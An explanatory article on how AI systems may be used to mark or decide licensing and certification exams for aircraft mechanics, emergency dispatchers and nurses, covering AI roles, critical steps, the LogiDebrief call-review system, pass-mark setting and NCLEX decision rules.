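# How an AI assessor should act when certifying people for safety-critical jobs

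## What a licence exam decides and where AI takes part

A licence is permission, usually from a government body, to do a job that the law bars unlicensed people from doing. Many places require one for aircraft maintenance, emergency dispatch and nursing, because a loose fitting, a missed question on the phone or a wrong dose can kill someone who could not judge the worker beforehand. To get a licence, a candidate usually needs some schooling, some supervised experience and a pass in one or more exams. Expert examiners, who are qualified people authorised to judge candidates in that occupation, have traditionally decided the parts of those exams that call for judgement. An AI assessor is an AI system that marks a candidate's performance or decides, alone or with people, whether the candidate passes.

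A licence is evidence that the holder reached a minimum level of competence, and it is meant to protect the public from people who fall short of that. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, point out that scores on such exams are not designed to predict success in the job or to rank the people who pass. A hospital that wants the best of ten licensed nurses needs a different test. For the same reason, an AI assessor is useful here mostly for distinguishing candidates who are barely safe from those who are not quite safe, and it adds little by separating good candidates from excellent ones.

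Unlike a licence, a voluntary certificate is not required to practise. A US doctor needs a licence from a state medical board to treat anyone, and may then seek a specialty certificate, in radiology for example, as proof of more advanced skill. The names do not reliably distinguish the two. Margolis and colleagues note that teachers' "certification" is often compulsory and so amounts to a licence, and Florida "certifies" its 911 dispatchers but requires all of them to hold the certificate. The useful test is whether failing keeps a person out of the job or only denies them a title.

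### How the three occupations assess people now

A US aircraft mechanic first takes a written knowledge test. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Mechanic General, Airframe, and Powerplant Airman Certification Standards* (2021) then requires an examiner to question the candidate aloud on every topic they got wrong, and to ask extra questions that online software picks at random. The candidate may not consult manuals during this oral test. They may use them in the practical projects that follow, such as fitting safety wire to bolts, tracing a fault in a circuit or measuring the angle of a propeller blade, while the examiner keeps asking about the work and its risks. Where applicable, the work must be good enough to return the aircraft to service. Any disregard for safety means failure. The examiner personally watches every project and decides whether the candidate meets the standard.

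Emergency dispatchers have no single route to certification. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) define the job as answering and transferring 911 calls and sending police, fire and ambulance crews. Florida has required certification since October 2012, with a 232-hour curriculum and a state exam, according to APCO International, the association for emergency communications staff. The State of Oregon's *Emergency Medical Dispatcher* page lists a course, a first-aid certificate and a job at a dispatch centre as requirements, but no exam. Private bodies add their own credentials. Priority Dispatch, a training company, describes a certificate that requires a test by the IAED, an international dispatch academy, and a score of at least 80% on a further exam every two years. Candidates may keep the protocol, the script of questions and instructions for callers, open during the later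 exam. One of APCO International's courses ends with a practical exercise in which the candidate and the instructor talk one to one by phone. Supervisors also listen to a sample of working dispatchers' real calls. Across the three occupations, AI has advanced furthest in this kind of call review, which is discussed below.

Nurses in the United States take the NCLEX, a computer-based exam that adapts to the candidate. After each answer the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks the next question to suit, until the exam meets one of a few fixed stopping rules. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* states that the computer decides who passes, and it defines the passing standard as the minimum ability needed to practise safely and effectively at entry level. People write the questions, fix the right answers and set the standard, and the computer applies a statistical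 model to the responses, so the NCLEX is not an AI assessor in any interesting sense. The computer never has to interpret what a nurse does at a bedside, which nursing schools judge earlier, during clinical placements.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

People choose the pass mark, which is supposed to represent minimum safe competence. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, has just set 15 criteria and a 75% minimum for its practical driving test (Abed, 2026, *UAE sets 15 criteria for practical driving test, 75% minimum pass mark*). Although the mark is an exact number, a candidate can land on the wrong side of it because of a bad day, a lucky set of tasks or a marker's mistake.

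Suppose 100 would-be dispatchers each handle a simulated call about a cardiac arrest. A panel of expert examiners listens to every recording and finds that 80 candidates meet the standard and 20 do not. We treat these verdicts as the reference decisions. An AI assessor marks the same recordings with a pass mark of 75 out of 100, and passes 76 of the 80 fit candidates and 3 of the 20 unfit ones. The 4 fit candidates it fails are false fails. The 3 unfit candidates it passes are false passes, so its false-pass rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. It agrees with the panel on 93 of the 100 candidates, which sounds much better than the false-pass rate. The panel's verdicts are the best reference available, but some of them may be wrong too.

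In a normal exam season there is no such panel. Margolis and colleagues explain that a licensing body can estimate how many candidates near the pass mark it has probably misjudged, but cannot tell which ones. Later events seldom reveal them. Ideally, the evidence would show that people who pass go on to work competently and people who fail do not, but nobody can collect the second half for a licence because people who fail never practise. People who pass wrongly do practise, but their mistakes are hard to trace back to an exam, since a patient's outcome also depends on teamwork, the hospital's systems and the patient. An inquiry into a death will usually look first at the shift, the equipment and the procedure, and may never consider an assessment from six years earlier.

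Resits let competent candidates who failed try again, but they also give incompetent ones more chances to pass by luck. Examiners rarely retest people who pass, so a wrong pass is less likely to be corrected than a wrong fail.

Voluntary certificates partly avoid this problem, because people without one still work and leave a record. In US internal medicine, certified physicians are five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones, according to research that Margolis and colleagues cite. But certification is different from licensing, and doctors who seek certification may differ from those who don't in ways the exam doesn't measure. *Testing times for Tatweer in Abu Dhabi* (ITS International, 2024) describes another partial remedy, used for driving tests. The authorities in Abu Dhabi compare test data with later driving behaviour and crashes and adjust the weight of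 each criterion, though the data still exclude unlicensed people.

All of this matters more for an AI assessor than for a human one. A careless examiner passes a few people who should have failed, but a flaw in a widely used AI assessor would let through every candidate with the same weakness, at every test centre, possibly for years before anyone noticed.

### Four roles for the AI, and who uses them

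How much damage such a flaw can do depends on the power the AI has. From least to most, the roles are:

1. Checking human marks. Examiners mark as before, and the AI picks out marks that look odd so that someone takes another look.
2. Second marker. An examiner and the AI each mark the performance, and a rule settles what happens when they differ.
3. First marker with human review. The AI marks first, and a person confirms or changes the result, either for every candidate or only for some.
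4. Sole decider. The AI's verdict stands without a person looking at the performance.

The American Board of Radiology does not use AI in any marking. It certifies US radiologists, who need a separate state licence to practise. In August 2026, its president-elect, president and executive director called it an "inviolable requirement" that humans remain responsible for scores and certification decisions (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026, *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*). The board says in *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* that it does not currently use AI in certification decisions. It also bans the use of generative AI to produce exam content, including images, partly for copyright reasons it explained in *ABR Plans to Use AI*. It will consider piloting AI under human oversight in low-risk areas, such as improving how well the questions cover the field.

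Other certifiers leave more room for AI. The NCCA, which accredits US certification programmes, said in draft guidance that programmes must carefully evaluate AI's influence on essential decisions, including scoring, but it did not ban that influence. NCCA (2024) is stricter about governance, where AI may not replace qualified people. The Canadian board for safety professionals expects that AI systems may make decisions, and its guidelines commit it to tracking them, taking responsibility for them and telling candidates where it uses AI (BCRSP, 2025).

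Clear public examples of AI in the two weaker roles, checking examiners and acting as a second marker, are scarce in licensing. The closest example of a check on examiners is the smart track system that Dubai announced for its road test. It uses face recognition to identify both the examiner and the candidate, and gives the testing department data for following up the quality of testing, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Launching Smart Track for testing drivers at all driving centres*. The best-known example of AI as a second marker is in the TOEFL, an English language exam. TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, reports that a human rater and an AI have traditionally both scored every spoken response.

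The power of an AI first marker depends on how much people check. Its mark is close to a suggestion if an examiner watches every performance afresh, but if people open only the cases the AI picks out, the AI comes close to deciding all the others alone.

Long Beach, California, is closer to the second arrangement. The city takes roughly 600,000 emergency calls a year. Supervisors used to review calls by hand, against a national standard of at least 2%, or 12,000 calls. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reported that a program called CommsCoach would score every call for the dispatcher's professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement, and that the scores would form part of each employee's evaluation. Supervisors would review the calls the program flags and coach staff. The contract costs $68,000 a year, or about eleven cents a call, and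 the vendor, GovWorx, says around 250 other emergency call centres use the program. It was still a pilot in April. Hoodline's *Long Beach Pilots AI To Score 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of local reporting published that month, added that supervisors would still issue the final evaluations and that one dispatcher was sceptical of the grading.

The program scores dispatchers who already have the job. A bad score may lead to coaching or hurt an evaluation, but it does not decide who becomes a dispatcher. The weak point is that a poorly handled call can get a good score. That call isn't flagged, and no supervisor hears it unless the city also keeps reviewing unflagged calls at random. Scoring all 600,000 calls instead of 12,000 is an improvement only to the extent that the scores are right.

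### Where a machine already decides

There is no public record of an AI deciding the practical part of a licence for mechanics, dispatchers or nurses. The US licence exam for architects included computer-scored design tasks for a time. According to Margolis and colleagues, the architects' registration council later dropped them because the profession had changed and the exam's simplified drawing software was too unlike real work.

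In Dubai, every learner driver must pass a theory test, a yard test of five manoeuvres (parking, a hill, sudden braking and so on) and a road test. The city's transport authority announced in 2019 that a processor on board the car now decided the yard test without human intervention, after 108,603 such tests at 15 yards. An official quoted by RTA (2019) said it was a benefit that nobody could challenge the result. The version the authority introduced in September 2026 tracks the car to within two centimetres and uses cameras to judge mirror checks, blind-spot checks and hand position, and again no human helps calculate the result. Learners can replay their errors afterwards (Ahmed, *Dubai driving tests get smarter with AI-powered system*). This is the clearest case of a machine alone deciding a practical licence test. However, the machine can only block a licence, because a learner who passes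 in the yard must still pass the road test, which may catch a false pass.

Abu Dhabi's test car also determines the result automatically, by adding up points for each fault, ITS International reports. In Pakistan's Punjab province, a test car fails anyone who uses reverse gear more than once, according to the newspaper Dawn.

In India, Microsoft's *HAMS* project puts a smartphone on the windscreen and lets candidates drive a test track with no inspector in the car. It went live in Dehradun in July 2019 and had run more than 10,000 tests by February 2021. Microsoft reports 98% accuracy, without saying what that was measured against, and a pass rate of 54%, compared with over 90% under the earlier manual tests. According to The Tribune's *Punjab*, a pilot of the same technology at Mohali, in the state of Punjab, cut the pass rate for car drivers from nearly 90% to 40%, and the state decided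 to extend it to all 32 of its automated tracks.

Much of the fall in those pass rates may come from unfit drivers finally failing, but an assessor that wrongly failed competent drivers would lower the rates too. Without reference decisions on the same drives, nobody can say how much of the fall each explains. Mohali also changed more than the marking. Its old system was automated too, and investigators had found agents reusing old test videos and sending stand-ins to drive. The new system scans the candidate's iris, so part of the fall there is probably the loss of passes that candidates had not earned themselves.

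These systems mostly measure physical things, such as where the car went, whether the seat belt was on and which way the driver looked. Firoz reports in *One wrong move, and AI spots it* that an Indian tool meant to judge how safely a person drives, not just how they steer, was still in trial in November 2026.

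## Choosing which parts of the exam an AI may judge

Unlike much of a driving test, the standards for mechanics, dispatchers and nurses rarely come down to events that a sensor can record. "Handles the call safely" covers dozens of separate judgements, and an AI may be reliable on some of them and useless on others. Whoever runs the exam therefore has to split it up before deciding what to hand over:

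1. Write the standard as requirements that an observer could answer with yes or no, and state when each one applies.
2. Mark the critical steps, meaning actions whose omission or error fails the candidate whatever the total score.
3. For each requirement, ask whether the recording contains the evidence needed to answer it. The recording includes everything the exam captures: video, sound, tool readings, software logs and paperwork.
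4. Assign the requirement to the AI, to an expert examiner or to both.

Expert examiners should do the first two steps before anyone chooses software. Otherwise the exam is likely to drift towards what the software can detect.

### Writing requirements that mean what they should

When a caller reports that someone has a heart problem, the dispatcher must find out whether the patient has chest pain. *AI-Based Quality Assurance*, a column in the journal of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, explains why "asked about chest pain" is too loose a requirement. The academy knows of at least seven ways dispatchers ask this question, and it considers a couple of them completely wrong and one of them malpractice. "Has s/he had any chest pain?" leaves the caller unsure whether pain from last week counts. "S/he doesn't have chest pain, does s/he?" leads the caller towards a no, and dispatchers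 often use it when the pain seems slight. An AI asked only whether the topic came up would correctly answer yes in both cases, and so would credit both questions.

This sort of question is common. In commercial call centres, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) gives a model the transcript and one yes-or-no question per step, such as whether the agent verified the caller's identity. The format is fine, but the wording of each question has to carry the whole standard. For chest pain, examiners could replace the loose requirement with three narrower ones:

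- The dispatcher asked whether the patient has chest pain now.
- The wording did not suggest an answer.
- The dispatcher entered the answer that the caller gave.

To judge the third requirement, the AI needs the log from the dispatch software as well as the audio, because a dispatcher can ask the questions perfectly and then click the wrong box. Candidates who merely recite the right keywords also earn less credit when the requirements are narrow.

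How closely dispatchers must follow the scripted wording is harder to decide. The IAED column insists that a word or two can make a question lethal, yet it gives "Does s/he have any chest pain?" as the protocol's question and then criticises the word "any". The IAED's *Applying Reasonableness* is more relaxed. It tells reviewers to ask whether a departure from the script was clearly an error, and whether it helped the dispatcher manage the call or follow the protocol. One of the academy's standards requires dispatchers to ask questions as written, but others accept variations that suit the call. An AI that only compared words with the script would fail a dispatcher who sensibly rephrased a question for a confused caller. A workable compromise is to give the AI lists of acceptable and failing wordings, and leave anything else to an examiner.

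The academy also argues that each call has at least 12 sections, each with its own logic, and that no vendor comes close to scoring all of them accurately. It adds that AI can review calls properly only against firm written standards, because it can't check compliance with a guideline that dispatchers may ignore. However, the academy has a commercial interest here. Together with Priority Dispatch, it forbids other companies to use its protocols in AI services without a licence, and the column says its own AI review product is nearing release. The chest-pain example is persuasive despite that interest, but the claim that every rival falls far short is less persuasive because the column offers no test results.

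### Critical steps

A simulated cardiac arrest call might be marked on 25 requirements worth 4 points each, with a pass mark of 75. A candidate who met 24 of them but never found out where the patient was would score 96 and pass, even though no ambulance could reach the patient. Adding up points makes sense when a strength can make up for a weakness, as clear instructions may make up for a brusque manner, but nothing else in the call makes up for a missing address. A candidate should therefore pass only if the total reaches the pass mark *and* every critical step is correct.

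Aircraft maintenance has used a stricter rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Mechanic General, Airframe, and Powerplant Practical Test Standards* (2021), a candidate who fell short on any element they performed failed that subject area, and therefore that section of the test, however well they did on the other elements. Grounds for failure included exceeding a tolerance in the maintenance instructions, failing to follow an approved procedure, and any act or omission that forced the examiner to step in for safety.

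Emergency dispatch reviewers grade errors by seriousness. *The Dreaded Word 'Non-Compliant'* (Braunschweiger, 2016) explains that a call with up to four minor deviations can still count as compliant. In Ireland, the National Ambulance Service's *NASCC033 Ambulance Control Quality Assurance System Policy* classes failing to read out a complete set of instructions as a critical error, along with failing to move to a more suitable section when the caller gives new information. It also grades dispatchers by the percentage of life-support instructions they followed, with 50% or less counting as critical. A percentage alone would be a poor safeguard, because a dispatcher could follow 90% of the instructions and leave out chest compressions. Both schemes are for reviewing staff rather than licensing them, but an exam could also grade errors by seriousness.

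Not every step that sounds serious should count as critical. *Quality Considerations* (Schultz, 2025) describes a caller who lists several heart complaints, mentioning "chest discomfort" halfway through, and a dispatcher who opens the heart problems protocol instead of the chest pain one. This breaks the academy's selection rules, but the two protocols share four of their five codes at the level in question, so the patient may well get the same response and the caller the same instructions. Schultz doubts that such an error always deserves a critical mark and suggests looking at whether it changed the help sent or the instructions given, which is a good test for an exam too.

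A longer list of critical steps also makes the AI more likely to fail a competent candidate by mistake. If an AI wrongly reports 2% of completed steps as missing, it would fail 2% of flawless candidates on an exam with one critical step. With ten critical steps and independent errors, it would fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The opposite error, crediting a critical step the candidate missed, is more dangerous because it can pass someone unfit.

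### What the recording can show

The FAA's certification standards call for a mechanic to be able to "determine and properly torque aircraft hardware" and to install safety wire, which stops a fastener from working loose. An exam could test both skills by having the candidate tighten a set of bolts to the correct torque, or turning force, and then wire them. A camera, a worksheet and a wrench that logs its readings would capture much of the task, but not all of it.

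| Requirement | Where the evidence is | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the correct torque value for the bolt | Worksheet and manual | AI |
| Uses a wrench with a current calibration | Wrench serial number and calibration record | AI |
| Tightens every bolt, in the right order | Video | AI, or an examiner if a hand blocks the view |
| Reaches the specified torque | Wrench log matched to the video | AI and examiner |
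| Starts with clean, undamaged threads | Close inspection before assembly | Examiner |
| Routes the safety wire so that it resists loosening | Close-up photograph | AI and examiner |
| Leaves the wire taut | Touch | Examiner |

The wrench reading is the most misleading piece of evidence. It shows how much torque the candidate applied, but without the video nobody knows which bolt they tightened. Even on the right bolt, the log can show the correct torque when the bolt is badly fastened. Preload, the tension in the tightened bolt, holds the parts together, and the FAA expects mechanics to know how torque relates to it. Oil on the threads reduces friction, so the same torque stretches the bolt further than intended, while damaged threads add friction, so it stretches less.

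Written records and paint marks have a similar weakness. A worksheet entry shows only that the candidate wrote a figure down, and a stripe of torque seal, a paint that cracks if a fitting later moves, shows only that someone applied it. An AI can help by comparing the worksheet with the wrench's log. If the worksheet lists eight tightened bolts and the wrench logged seven, either the equipment failed or the candidate recorded work they did not do. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* includes a similar check, in which the model gets a conversation and a log of actions and must decide whether the agent claimed an action it did not perform.

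In a nursing exam, a candidate might give a mannequin an injection in the upper arm. Video can show whether the candidate cleaned their hands, asked the patient's name, held the needle at the right angle and put it in the sharps bin. A barcode scanner can record whether the wristband and the drug match the prescription. A close-up of the syringe shows the dose if the markings are legible, and the chart shows what the candidate recorded afterwards.

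Whether a nurse has found the right injection site is hard to judge from video. The nurse feels for a bony point at the top of the arm and measures down from it, but video shows only fingers on a shoulder, not whether they found the bone. The needle may also brush a sleeve for a fraction of a second on the side facing away from the camera. An examiner in the room should judge both, unless the exam adds equipment that captures them, such as a mannequin with sensors under the skin. Some of the most dangerous injection errors (wrong patient, wrong drug, wrong dose) do leave good records, whereas the bolt's most important property leaves almost none.

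Asking candidates to describe what they are doing can't reliably fill such gaps. Saying "I'm locating the bone now" is evidence that the candidate knows the step, not that they did it, and an AI working from a transcript could easily credit the sentence as the action. The AI also needs to be able to answer "can't tell" as well as yes or no, because the candidate may have done a step that the camera missed. Even when the evidence is complete, the AI may misread it, so each item still needs testing against expert examiners.

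### How LogiDebrief splits a call

A system in Nashville already does much of this for emergency calls. Chen, An and colleagues (*LogiDebrief*, 2025) worked with the city's emergency communications department to turn its call-taking manuals into 2,215 requirements. The requirements cover 57 types of call, from burglary to drowning, and six life-threatening situations, such as childbirth and a blocked airway. Each has preconditions that determine when it applies.

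For an animal bite, for example, the dispatcher should normally advise the caller to raise the bitten limb. If the animal was a snake, the dispatcher should warn the caller not to. In simplified form, the snake rule is:

(animal bite ∧ snake) → ◇[0,T] "warns the caller not to raise the limb"

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if so, then", and ◇[0,T] means "at least once between the start and the end of the call". This notation is signal temporal logic, which engineers use to state what must happen in a sequence of events and by when. A shorter interval sets a deadline, so a program can check a requirement such as "asks for the address within the first three turns".

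The system then reviews a call in three steps:

1. **Work out what kind of call it is.** A language model answers yes or no to whether the call needs fire, police or medical help. It next picks out the type of incident, considering only types that belong to those services, and looks for any of the six life-threatening situations. This removes most of the requirements.
2. **Check the requirements that remain.** For each one, the model looks for the preconditions in the transcript. If they are absent, the program drops the requirement. If they are present, the model answers whether the call-taker performed the action. Some checks use other tools, such as a map service that tests whether an address exists.
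3. **Combine the answers.** Fixed logic fills in a review form with "yes", "no", "refused" or "not applicable". A conditional check gets a "no" if any one of its requirements failed, and the call-taker gets an explanation that names the missed step.

In the address check, for example, the call-taker must ask for the address early, verify it against something nearby and confirm it again before hanging up. Skipping any of these steps gives a "no". If the caller will not give an address, the result is "refused", so the call-taker is not blamed. The language model answers small questions throughout, and never has to consider the whole rulebook at once or decide the result of the call.

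Chen and colleagues compared this with giving a model the whole task in one long prompt. They used 1,244 real calls that Nashville's quality reviewers had already assessed, and reported F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 100. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, LogiDebrief scored 94 to 96 on individual checks. The same model scored 88 with a long prompt that included extracts from the manuals and worked examples. On complete forms, which counted as correct only if every entry was right, LogiDebrief scored 94 and the long prompt scored 59. OpenAI's o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 64 without the logic.

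The logic cannot make up for a model's wrong answers to the small questions. With Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, LogiDebrief also scored only 59 on complete forms. But length itself seems to reduce accuracy. In an earlier trial, Llama's success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as the material grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

GPT-4o's score on complete forms under LogiDebrief is surprisingly high, almost the same as its score on single checks. A form contains several checks, so if errors fell at random, the score on complete forms should be noticeably lower, as it was with the long prompt. The errors may cluster in a few difficult calls, but Chen and colleagues do not explain the result. Anyone considering such a system for an exam should ask for the raw counts, especially the number of errors on critical steps, since a wrong entry for CPR matters more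 than one for the caller's phone number.

Real calls are also a limited test, because working professionals rarely make mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 13,200 simulated calls, in which the call-taker knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the required actions. LogiDebrief with GPT-4o still scored between 94 and 95 on complete forms. This result is encouraging for an exam, where weak performances matter most. However, these call-takers followed scripts, so they either took an action or left it out. A nervous candidate is more likely to complete only part of an action, for instance by starting the CPR instructions and losing count.

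The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better. Splitting the call would be worthwhile even if the accuracy gap closed completely, because an examiner who disagrees with a result can trace it to one requirement and one answer, and correct that requirement for every later candidate.

### From reviewing calls to marking candidates

Nashville uses LogiDebrief for training and quality review, not for licensing or during live calls. Over four weeks of active use between November 2024 and January 2025, it reviewed the 1,244 calls alongside people and another 457 on its own. Staff had been reviewing about 3% of calls by hand, at 11.5 minutes each, while the system needed less than 6 seconds per minute of audio. It sends answers with a stated confidence below 70% to a person. In a blind comparison, 25 of 27 participants, most of them trainees,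 preferred its feedback to that of human reviewers. Their preference is some evidence that the feedback was clear, but little evidence that it was right.

*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a later system in the same city that is closer to an exam. Trainees use ordinary telephone equipment to take calls from an AI that plays the caller, and the system then marks the trainees against 1,651 requirements. In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. Quality reviewers check its results against the recordings before the training staff see them.

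Chen and Ma found that 28% of the errors trainees reported were the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee complained that the system had denied them credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that they had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without checking the spelling or a cross street. The trainee believed that asking for the address counted as verifying it. A system that checked only whether the address came up would have given this trainee full marks and left the mistake uncorrected.

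Splitting up the call does not by itself prevent that kind of looseness. One of LogiDebrief's requirements is that the call-taker "checked patient breathing". A model might accept "He's breathing fine, isn't he?" as meeting it, which is the same problem as in the chest-pain example. An expert needs to consider what bad performance each of the 2,215 requirements would let through.

A candidate's failure to ask a question can also hide a precondition from the AI. If a candidate never asks what kind of animal bit the patient, the word "snake" may never appear in the transcript. The program would then drop the snake rule, and might even credit the candidate for advising the caller to raise the limb. This is hard to avoid with real calls, because reviewers know only what the caller mentioned. In an exam, the examiners wrote the scenario and know that the animal was a snake, so they should set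 the preconditions themselves and have the AI judge only what the candidate did about them.

### Choosing the kind of marking system

"AI marking" covers systems with very different properties. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, compares four kinds. The paper is about school and vocational qualifications rather than licences, but the differences between the systems come from the technology, so they apply here too.

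| Kind of system | Can experts fully interpret how it reaches a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Who controls the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that scores features chosen by its designers, trained on human-marked answers | Yes | Yes | The builders, fully |
| Deep neural network trained on human-marked answers | No | Yes | The builders, fully |
| Language model with extra training on human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | The builders, for the extra training only |
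| General-purpose language model following a prompt | No | Not necessarily | Not the builders |

The last kind is the easiest to set up, because one model can mark many tasks without examples from each, but an exam body has the least control over it. If the same recording can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, a candidate who failed has an obvious complaint. The older engines give the same recording the same result, but someone must build each one for its task, and they inherit any bias in the human marks they learned from. According to Williamson, a general-purpose model that was not trained on those marks avoids that bias but may have others from its training data.

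Different parts of an exam can use different kinds of assessor. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a wrench reading falls within a tolerance and get it right every time. Judging whether a dispatcher's question was leading requires some understanding of language, so a language model is the better tool. LogiDebrief combines the two approaches. A model answers small questions, and rules that people can inspect and that always work the same way combine the answers, but nobody can fully interpret the model that produces each answer.

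The final step is to assign each requirement to the AI, to examiners or to both. The AI can judge requirements where the recording holds the evidence, the wording leaves little to interpret, and the AI has done well in tests against examiners. Examiners should judge whatever depends on touch, on being in the room or on whether a departure from procedure was sensible. Both should judge critical steps that the AI can see, at least until the AI has a long record of judging them correctly. Some regulators limit the choice further. Ofqual, for instance, does not allow AI alone to determine a student's mark, though it supports work on using AI to check human markers. Williamson concludes that evidence for AI marking has to be specific to the qualification, its candidates and its tasks. A nursing board that had tested an AI on injections, for example, would need new evidence before letting it mark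 wound dressings.

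## Setting the pass rule and counting wrong passes and wrong failures

After the AI and the examiners have judged each requirement, a rule has to turn their answers into a pass or a fail. Failing a candidate for getting a critical step wrong is easy to defend, since the error could kill someone. The pass mark for the total score is harder to justify, because a dispatcher who scores 75 is hardly any safer than one who scores 74.

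### How experts choose the pass mark

Licensing bodies most often use some version of the Angoff method, according to Margolis and colleagues. For the simulated cardiac arrest call, with 25 requirements worth 4 points each, a modified Angoff procedure might go like this:

1. A panel of experts agrees on what a minimally qualified candidate looks like, meaning a dispatcher who is only just safe to work.
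2. For each requirement, every expert estimates what share of such dispatchers would meet it. An expert who thinks 80% of them would confirm the caller's phone number gives that requirement 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points.
3. Each expert's points add up to a suggested pass mark. Three experts might arrive at 70, 74 and 81.
4. The panel takes the average, here 75.
5. The experts see how many real candidates would fail at that mark, and may revise their estimates.

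The second step is difficult because experts who qualified long ago may forget how little a beginner knows and set the mark too high, while those who underestimate how hard candidates prepare may set it too low. As a check, some panels use the Hofstee method, in which the experts state the highest and lowest failure rates and pass marks they would accept. If the Angoff result would fail 40% of candidates and nobody on the panel thinks more than 20% are unsafe, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

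The Angoff method suits exams made up of separate questions. In a practical exam, the panel can instead watch whole performances, sort them into acceptable and unacceptable, and find the score that best separates the two groups. If an AI will do the marking, the panel should use the AI's scores to find this pass mark. If it used examiners' scores, an AI that tends to mark three points higher would give 75 to a performance that examiners would give 72, lowering the standard without anyone deciding to. A new version of the AI could also mark differently, so the panel should check the pass mark against its scores too.

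All of these methods still require a policy decision, because the right pass mark depends partly on how much risk the public should bear. The board of the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the NCLEX, considers its expert panel's result along with other information. NCSBN's *Passing Standard* lists the rest as the exam's past standards and results, a yearly survey of employers and educators about new nurses' competence, and the educational readiness of school leavers who want to become nurses. School leavers' readiness helps describe who is likely to apply but doesn't show what a safe nurse must be able to do.

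Margolis and colleagues note that experienced practitioners may want a higher pass mark because it limits competition, while educators may want a lower one because pass rates reflect on their schools. They cite a recommendation that experienced practitioners, recently licensed ones and educators take part equally in setting it. An AI could help such a panel by telling it how many past candidates would have failed at each possible mark, but a body that answers to the public should choose the mark.

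### Error near the pass mark

The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between the score a candidate gets and the score they would average over many equivalent exams. This error can be larger at some scores than at others. The *conditional* standard error of measurement is the error for candidates at one particular score. For a licence, the error at the pass mark matters most.

A candidate whose true score is 72, three points too low to pass, has about a 7% chance of passing by luck if the standard error near the pass mark is 2 points, and about a 31% chance if it is 6 points. For a candidate whose true score is 95, a standard error of 6 points would almost never change the result. A vendor could truthfully advertise an average error of 2 points for an AI whose error is 6 points near the pass mark, where errors matter most. This is quite likely to happen, since very good and very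 bad performances are easier to mark than borderline ones and may well outnumber them.

Licensing bodies also report decision consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same result if they retook the exam with different questions, without having learned anything or become tired. NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) reports a value of 0.90 for first-time, US-educated candidates for the registered nurse exam. There were 192,916 of them in 2025, so roughly 19,000 would have got the opposite result on such a retake.

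Nobody actually makes candidates sit the exam twice to find this out. NCSBN's *Reliability of the NCLEX examinations* explains how to estimate it from one sitting. For each candidate, the probability that their true ability is above the standard is

P = Φ((estimated ability − passing standard) / standard error)

where Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability, using the bell curve. The chance of two matching results is P² + (1 − P)², and decision consistency is the average of this over all candidates. For a candidate estimated to be exactly at the standard, P is 0.5 and so is the chance of matching results.

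A high consistency figure does not mean that the decisions are right. An AI that always gives credit for leading questions will keep passing the same unsafe dispatchers and still score as very consistent. Marking the same recording twice is even less informative, because it doesn't show how much the result depended on which tasks the candidate happened to get.

Schauber and Homer, in *Challenging the Norm*, recommend judging exams by classification accuracy, the share of candidates whom the exam puts on the correct side of the pass mark, with reliability as a complement. They found that where 5% of candidates or fewer fail, 50 questions were enough on average to classify 95% correctly. However, if 5% of candidates deserve to fail, passing everyone is also 95% accurate. Schauber and Homer also stress the balance between false passes and false fails.

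### How the NCLEX decides

A computer has applied the NCLEX pass rule since 1994, and the rule is public. The exam places candidates and questions on one scale, measured in logits (log-odds units). In the basic model, a candidate with ability θ has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty b. When ability and difficulty match, the probability is 50%. The computer selects questions close to that level while keeping the mix of topics within set limits, because a question that the candidate is almost certain to get right or wrong provides little information about their ability.

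The passing standard for registered nurses is 0.00 logits. NCSBN's board raised it from −0.42 in five steps between 1998 and 2013, and in April 2026 kept it at 0.00 for another three years. A candidate who just meets the standard now has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, up from 40% before the increases.

NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) sets out three ways for the exam to end:

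- **The 95% confidence rule.** Once the candidate has answered at least 85 questions, the computer stops as soon as it is 95% certain that their ability is above or below the standard.
- **The maximum-length rule.** After 150 questions, the computer drops the 95% requirement. The candidate passes if the final estimate is at or above the standard, and otherwise fails.
- **The time rule.** A candidate who runs out of time after five hours fails if they have answered fewer than 85 questions. Otherwise the final estimate decides.

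The bulletin does not give the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95%. Julian and Bontempo (1996), in *Investigation into Decision Rules for NCLEX Candidates Who Run Out of Time*, give it as 1.65, which fits the current wording. A margin of 1.65 standard errors leaves a 5% chance of error on one side of the estimate, while the more familiar 1.96 splits that 5% between both sides.

Suppose a candidate's estimate is 0.25 logits above the standard. With a standard error of 0.20, the candidate needs an estimate more than 1.65 × 0.20 = 0.33 logits above the standard to pass, so the computer gives another question. With a standard error of 0.15, the threshold is 1.65 × 0.15 = 0.2475, and the candidate just passes. A multiplier of 1.96 would raise the second threshold to 0.294, and the exam would continue.

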